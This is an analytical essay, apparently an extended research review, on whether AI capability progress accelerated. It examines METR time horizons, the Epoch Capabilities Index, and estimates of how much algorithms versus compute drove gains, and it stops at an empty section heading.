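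Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

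Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the 12-hour figure depends on reasonable choices in the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |

The second row is odd because the model's horizon drops when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. Fitting those failures makes the logistic curve fall more slowly, so it stays above 50% for longer. With no failures on 30-hour tasks to pull the curve down, a few failures on short tasks can add hours to the estimate.

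The horizon drops on private tasks mostly because they exclude four public machine-learning problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. Even so, removing them reduces a doubling in two months to a gain of about 20%, assuming that GPT-5.2's horizon stays near six hours.

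The correction for task lengths is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be the ones whose lengths METR overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, Barry adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. The result could easily be off, but the size of the effect is plausible.

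These uncertainties make the trend over the latest few months almost impossible to determine, but they matter much less over two years. The time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives a doubling time of 88 days. With the corrected 7.6 hours for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 97 days, and even with 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, it is 107 days. No plausible error in this one score would bring the doubling time since 2024 back to seven months.

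METR issued its warning about readings above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. By September, it still had not published results for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The Time Horizon 1.1 series therefore provides little evidence about whether growth slowed or sped up after spring 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further update that METR published in November. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that are more open-ended and much longer, and it found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but they also change the test again, so an analyst would have to run older models on the new tasks before comparing growth rates.

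### The 50% and 80% horizons

METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It calculates this from the same curve:

$$h_{80} = h \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons and had grown at a similar rate. METR still describes the two trends as very similar. But both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% series is not independent evidence that progress sped up.

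For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was about twice as wide, with an 80% horizon of around 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Much of the extra gap may be measurement error, rather than a sign that the length of tasks models can sometimes do has grown faster than the length they can do reliably. Errors in the task lengths flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon of the best models and lowers the 80% horizon. After Barry's correction, the two horizons are 7.6 hours and 76 minutes, a ratio of six, down from about ten.

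An 80% horizon of an hour or two is far below the ceiling, in a range where METR has many more tasks, but it depends more on the shape of the curve than the 50% horizon does. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry found that giving all models the same $\beta$ predicted unseen results best. With a shared $\beta$, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so both series have the same doubling time.

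### Whether the tasks represent real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about how soon AI could replace workers. A program can score all of the tasks, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with others. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as novelty or a changing environment, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

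Witkin also criticizes the human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the 97 tasks that make up most of the range have times from only about three successful attempts each. METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also paid bonuses for speed and success. Solutions to some tasks were public, so models may have seen them in training.

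These objections weaken the case for reading a 12-hour horizon literally, but most of them matter less for the doubling time. If everyone METR hired took three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long and the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. Suppose METR overestimates the length of long tasks more than short ones, so that a measured tenfold increase is really a 6.3-fold increase. The doubling time since 2023 would then be 164 days instead of 131. Such an error is possible because METR relies heavily on estimates for the longest tasks.

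Kwa and colleagues found that performance on the messier half of their tasks had improved about as fast as on the rest, with no sign of a plateau. METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed a lot between domains. These results support the estimated growth rate, but Kwa and colleagues could not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks needed to automate software jobs.

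In a January 2026 reply to critics, METR's Thomas Kwa agreed that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements but stood by the core results (METR, 2026). The horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long an AI can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster than people. METR compares its human times with those of a new hire or freelancer. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

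Automatic scoring also misses weaknesses that people find when they review a model's work. *METR's Notes* summarizes a March 2026 study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Models also did poorly on the tasks in the November update that depend on judgement. For example, METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

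Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the strongest case that AI is both less capable on real work than on benchmarks and improving more slowly. In data from inside the companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The difference in how long contractors and maintainers take could account for much of this gap if the companies' task lengths refer to staff who know the code, but the benchmark estimates would still be about two to eight times as long.

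Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Slower growth would matter more for the doubling time than any gap in level. But *OpenAI's Research acceleration (2026)* shows rapid improvement on longer tasks. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

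Fitting a logistic curve to these two groups, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, reconciles the two findings. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are rough because they lie far below the task lengths used to fit the curve, but they are consistent with Naam's finding of slow growth. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so on this company's work the pace of progress depends heavily on the success rate an analyst chooses.

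## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a break in April 2024

METR's time horizons all come from one set of tasks, so a quirk in those tasks could distort the whole trend. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, and its record score also began to rise faster in 2024. The evidence is strongest for a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived. Growth has probably been faster since then too, but the estimated size of that increase depends heavily on one early model, GPT-4, and the faster growth may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

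### From many benchmarks to one score

The ECI joins old and new benchmarks into one scale because models tend to reach the ceiling of any single benchmark within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability $C_m$ equals the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises from there. Solving the formula for capability makes it easier to see how the scales join. If $p$ is the score, then

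$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

Suppose we test four models, A to D, on two benchmarks, but only B and C on both. We define the easy benchmark to have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The easy benchmark puts A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. B is one unit less capable than C, and the left-hand side of the equation is lower by 2 for B's score of 12% than for C's 50%, so the hard benchmark's slope is 2. D's score of 88% then puts it one unit above C. This places D three units above A, even though the two never took the same test.

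If only C took both tests, the slope of the hard benchmark could not be determined. D would be two units above C if the slope were 1, and half a unit above if it were 4. Estimates of recent progress therefore depend on accurate slopes for the newest benchmarks.

The real data have many more gaps than this. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

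The public index uses a more elaborate statistical model. Epoch AI rescales the scores from every fit to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the gain between their releases in June 2024 and August 2025 is 20 points by definition. An acceleration on the ECI therefore means that earlier gains are small relative to those 20 points.

Old scores also change whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data. A fit to data up to December 2025 gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 and GPT-5.2 152.0, but by September 2026 their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro when Fable 5 took the lead, and both have since risen by more than a point. These changes are smaller than the usual error of about three points. But models often set records by a point or less, so a refit can change which models belong in the frontier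 series.

### Dating the break

Ho and colleagues fitted the record scores with a line that bends once, at the date that gave the best fit. That date was April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just under the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. The threshold is not a test of statistical significance, and in their simulations the method often detected accelerations that had not occurred.

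A later analysis by Epoch AI used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. It also fitted two line segments that meet at the break, and randomly resampled the data to get 90% intervals.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break, points per year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break, points per year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
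| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two studies share most of their data, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one. The growth rates from Ho and colleagues convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year. On the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, the bent line scored 47.0 and a straight line scored 50.4, which is moderate evidence for a break. When Epoch AI resampled the records, the bent line scored better about 80% of the time.

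One of the 17 records probably has the wrong date. The analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, right after the supposed break. In Epoch AI's newer data, the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7. Replacing this record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 moves the break to about mid-May and raises the ratio to about two, so the mistake did not cause the acceleration.

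The date is harder to explain than the acceleration. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and more than three weeks after the end of its interval. Even if the change came in September, this method would find an earlier bend. Its two segments must meet, so the line has to start rising early to reach scores that had suddenly jumped.

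Separate trend lines for the two kinds of models show the size of this effect. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models by 14. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line when the first reasoning models came out. The two lines meet in early February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards, but the pace of progress need not have changed that month.

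### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared a wider range of trend shapes by fitting eight curves to each of four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and two indexes that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The table lists the curves from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, with $t$ in years.

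| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Bent line | a straight line, with one bend if the data justify it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

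A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until no data remained, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their forecast errors over six months, a compromise between testing a real forecast and having enough data to check it.

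Epoch AI ran the comparison on four versions of the data: the records alone, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a daily series that holds each record flat until the next, and a daily series that slopes from each record to the next.

Epoch AI also tested whether the ranking depended on a few observations. It dropped each model in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in a daily series, and ranked the curves again each time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 models, 5% is a single trial, so a curve qualified if removing one model put it ahead of the winner.

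Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On all three, the best forecasts came from the two separate lines, which have a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models. But several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Six-month forecasts are a weak test of such curves, because a straight line and a gently accelerating curve stay close together for that long.

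This comparison contains less information than the number of forecasts suggests, because they overlap and, on all three measures, cover the same episode, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI also drew a separate line for these models after seeing how well they had done, much as economists chose the 1973 break in US output.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, with a single straight line fitting the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. However, only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected.

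### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

None of the eight curves has a jump followed by growth at the old rate. Two separate lines could take that shape if their slopes were equal, but the fitted slopes differ. However, the slope for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, the first record in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The table shows that line refitted with the other nine non-reasoning records unchanged.

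| Treatment of GPT-4 | Non-reasoning growth per year | Jump in September 2024 | Reasoning slope compared with non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as published (126.2) | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.2× |
| Score at the bottom of its 90% interval (120.8) | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.6× |
| Left out | 10.8 | 4.9 | 1.3× |

Without GPT-4, the jump hardly changes, but the later slope goes from more than double the earlier one to about a third steeper. Leaving GPT-4 out also skews the comparison, because the early line then starts at the end of a nearly flat stretch. GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 in March 2022 supports a slow early trend, since it implies growth of only about 4 points a year up to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. Some of the acceleration therefore seems to have begun before reasoning models appeared, and among non-reasoning models.

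That early speed-up could have been a recovery from the slow period during GPT-4's lead, but recovery alone doesn't easily explain the 2026 scores. If the record had risen 8.3 points a year from GPT-4's score, it would have reached 153 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Reaching 162 by then would have required 11 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval for growth before the break.

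### Gains in mathematics and code

The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The ECI and the mathematics index also share some benchmarks. The three measures are therefore better evidence of one acceleration in these fields than of three separate ones.

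A single score can also hide how much a model's ability varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If models improve mainly at programming and the newest benchmarks mostly test programming, the index will rise faster than general ability.

### Whether the scale can show an acceleration

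A more basic objection is that AI capability has no natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI can rank models, but that the distances between their scores come from the assumed S-shaped curve. The formula uses the same curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching it. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the models. An analyst could then stretch the lower part of the scale until the 2024 bend disappeared.

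Epoch AI replies in its guide to the index that the scale is linear. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, so a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. But Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. They suggest that sparse data on early models may explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller.

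The evidence for a jump depends only on the order of the models' scores. No model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning beat o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. None had matched o1 when the non-reasoning series ended in February 2025, and the intervals of o1 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. Stretching the scale can change the ratio between the old and new slopes, but it cannot change these comparisons.

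The essay also questions whether the ECI and METR's time horizons confirm each other. Both show faster progress from 2024, but that might be because the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. The essay suggests that testers may have started "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models", which would skew the scale towards what those models do best.

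The fitted slopes are consistent with this. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or twice as steep without the penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. The ECI's formula should allow for such differences, but only if the slope estimates are accurate. In the example with four models, estimating the hard benchmark's slope as 1 instead of 2 would double the distance between C and D.

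METR's test could have a similar seam, because it joins very short tasks to much longer ones. If a long task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. The same improvement per step therefore looks like faster progress once models have mastered the short tasks and their scores depend on the long ones. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, has no such seam and showed no acceleration.

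The essay presents this explanation as far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, and the formula may have handled that correctly. Very easy and very hard benchmarks can also appear to have shallow slopes just because most models score near 0% or 100%. The essay's author did not refit the ECI with only the older or only the newer benchmarks, which would test the explanation more directly, though with much sparser data.

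For time horizons, the timing also suggests that the seam alone didn't cause the bend. The short tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023. If the seam were the only cause, faster growth should have started soon afterwards, but the horizon barely moved for more than a year. The seam may have made the acceleration look larger, but it probably didn't produce all of it. For the ECI, a tilt towards reasoning would mean that the gains were real but narrower than a general index suggests.

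### How much of the common factor follows the calendar

The ECI assumes that one underlying ability explains most benchmark results. Scores on different benchmarks do rise and fall together, but this could be partly because newer models are better at everything. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to know more words because both shoe size and vocabulary increase with age. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the shared pattern in AI scores follows release dates.

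Zhu took a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and used the 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Some configurations are the same model with different reasoning settings. Factor analysis uses a few hidden quantities, called factors, to explain why scores move together. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor ($R^2 = 0.505$).

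To remove the influence of time, Zhu predicted each benchmark score from the release date alone, subtracted the prediction, and repeated the analysis on what was left. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

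So the common factor probably reflects release dates in part, but models of the same age still tend to be good or bad at many things together. Adjusting for date can't show whether progress sped up, because it removes real improvement along with any distortion. As Zhu notes, later models are built with better data, algorithms and training. The study supports using a single index for broad comparisons, though the index loses some detail. In the methods that predicted best, three factors explained 81% of the variation in scores on a left-out economic benchmark, while a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%.

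### The index in 2026

The record has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The public index therefore shows no second acceleration through June 2026, although METR later estimated one for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the index.

Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 was still the record when Epoch AI downloaded the data on 1 September, twelve weeks after the model's release. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came close in July, with 161.1 and 161.6. By September, the trend line was at 165.2, almost three points above the record. The longest earlier wait between records in the reasoning era was 104 days, so this pause is not yet evidence of a slowdown.

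Epoch AI's projection gives a clearer test. It predicts a score of 168.0 for a record set on 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A record of 163 or 164 on that date would have continued the frontier series but fallen below the interval.

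## Compute, algorithms and one-time gains as sources of progress

A trend line uses only a measure's own history. Another way to judge whether progress will last is to estimate how much each cause contributed and how long each can continue. This input decomposition could show that a steady rise depends on a budget that is about to run out. But the causes have mostly grown together, so estimates of their contributions differ widely.

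### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, a developer who adopts it and keeps the same budget gets results that used to take twice as much. Researchers therefore define

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

The word "algorithmic" is loose here, because most estimates also include better training data. The yearly growth factors multiply, so the growth rates add up when $g$ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm:

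$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. In natural logarithms, that is 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71, so physical compute accounts for 59% of the growth. Now suppose the logarithmic growth rate of physical compute halves, which reduces its growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, progress slows by 30%.

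Analysts cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the gains that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these unexplained gains to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any mistake about the effect of compute therefore also changes the estimate for algorithms.

### The first estimate for language models

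The usual starting point is a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which had all the necessary data. The tests measured how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles or in an older collection of text, the Penn Treebank. The resulting error is called the loss, and they modelled it as

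$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{\mu t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{\delta t})^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $t$ is the date in years. Without the exponential terms, this is a standard scaling law, in which larger models and more text reduce the loss. With them, the same model size and amount of text give a lower loss each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so better algorithms add $\mu + \delta$ to the growth rate of effective compute.

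The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain per year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a contribution of about 22,000-fold from algorithms and about a million-fold from physical compute. No pair of models in the data shows a 22,000-fold saving, partly because early researchers didn't train very large models.

The smooth curve also includes at least one large jump. The transformer, a 2017 design that most language models now use, improved performance as much as using about 7.2 times the compute would have, a gain equal to nearly two years of average progress. To check whether algorithmic progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues allowed different rates before and after the start of a chosen year. Of the years they tried, from 2016 to 2020, only 2017 gave a pronounced difference. They did not consider this strong evidence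 of a speed-up, but they had too little data to rule out a moderate one.

### Why compute and date are hard to separate

Newer frontier models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute. Suppose capability depends on training compute $F$ and the date:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b\,t$$

A year of algorithmic progress then raises capability as much as multiplying compute by $e^{b/k}$. But if compute grows at an exactly constant rate $g$, then $\ln F$ is $gt$ plus a constant, and capability rises by $kg + b$ a year. The data then determine only this sum, not $k$ and $b$ separately. The best models gained 0.55 capability units a year while compute grew fivefold a year, and the table divides that gain between compute and algorithms.

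| Assumed effect of compute, $k$ | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 49× |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3.1× |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.25× |

All three rows fit the frontier series equally well because compute and date rise together, a problem statisticians call collinearity. In practice, some developers train smaller models than others in the same year, so compute and date are not perfectly correlated, but only those differences let a regression separate their effects.

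Those differences can mislead as well, because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the resulting bias can run in either direction. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, a regression attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because their algorithms are better, the regression overstates algorithmic progress. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimates were 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

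Whitfill also compared the 2024 estimate with controlled experiments. Ho and colleagues estimated the data exponent, $\beta$, at about 0.04, while experiments gave 0.37. If this difference is taken at face value, their growth rate is about nine times too high, and an apparent threefold gain per year would really be about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

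### Data that break the tie

Comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods isolates the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues made this comparison for three families of Meta's Llama models, using their 2025 capability index. The average $k$ was 0.168, which implies algorithmic progress of about sixfold a year. But the Llama 3.1 family alone implied 20-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why.

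Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, an exponent of 0.454. Algorithmic progress then follows from

$$g_{\text{algorithms}} = \frac{g_{\text{horizon}}}{0.454} - g_{\text{compute}}$$

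Their estimate of algorithmic improvement was about 3.5-fold a year. With horizons doubling every 3.5 months and compute growing fivefold a year, the same equation gives 38-fold a year. So either algorithms improved far faster after 2024, or something the equation leaves out, such as more computation per answer, lengthened the horizons.

Retraining old and new designs side by side is a cleaner test, because the researchers set the compute themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small modern transformers with LSTMs, the leading language-model design before 2017. The researchers also removed newer refinements from the transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, the refinements and the switch from LSTMs reduced it by a factor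 of 7.9 at small scale, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text multiplied the gain by a further 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

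That extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the total a lot. Training an LSTM with as much compute as a 2023 model used would test the extrapolation directly, but would cost much more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 on datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data contributed more to progress than better designs, but they warn against reading this result naively.

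Aaron Scher's MIRI analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given score. This catch-up measure gives much higher figures, perhaps because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's output without counting the larger model's compute. Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 estimate, reviewed most of this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and made a guess that includes training after the initial text-prediction stage.

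| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×; later 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | depends on averaging |
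| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

Several other figures are close to threefold a year, including three listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but they measure different things. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) based its threefold figure on the price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

### If compute growth slows

Gains that depend on scale undermine the basic equation, which treats compute and algorithms as separate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a type of transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. It saves a constant factor of two in compute over a standard transformer, but its saving over an LSTM grows 63% a year because developers keep using more compute.

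In the earlier example, halving the growth rate of compute slowed progress by 30%. If all algorithmic gains came from larger scale, the slowdown would be closer to 50%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also get 50%, because they assume that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute too. Adding researchers' labour to the model lowers the figure to about 45%. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend.

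However, developers might adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding compute, and that under a long-term limit on compute they might find better ways to use small training runs. Recent data are also less clear about scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the effect of compute on a general-knowledge benchmark had grown since late 2022. The estimates were higher in later periods, but none of the increases was statistically significant. This result is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, because both of the large changes they identified came before late 2022.

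Algorithmic gains at a given scale may also be uneven across subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimated the best scores that models reached with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well. In mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well, the attainable score kept rising.

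### The case that recent gains are one-time

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reasoning models had progressed through reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and that neither could keep growing at the same pace.

Reinforcement learning started from such a small share of training compute that developers could expand it with little increase in the total. The first two rows below correspond to rough figures for o1 and its successor o3 in Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* Compute for the first stage of training is set to 1.

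| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in total after a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind and might take one more tenfold step, after which he expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

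Ord also used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate the returns to computation. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times as much.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model he assumed it was built on, to see how much of the improvement came from longer answers. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below the line the older model fell. This gap is the gain from training when answer length is held fixed.

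| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest answers used about 30 times as much computation. Unlike training, which developers pay for once, longer answers add to the cost every time someone uses the model. A company can afford one 30-fold increase if answers start out cheap, but a few more would make AI more expensive than human labour. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it cannot show whether later reasoning models improved in the same way.

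### Larger tasks also cost people more

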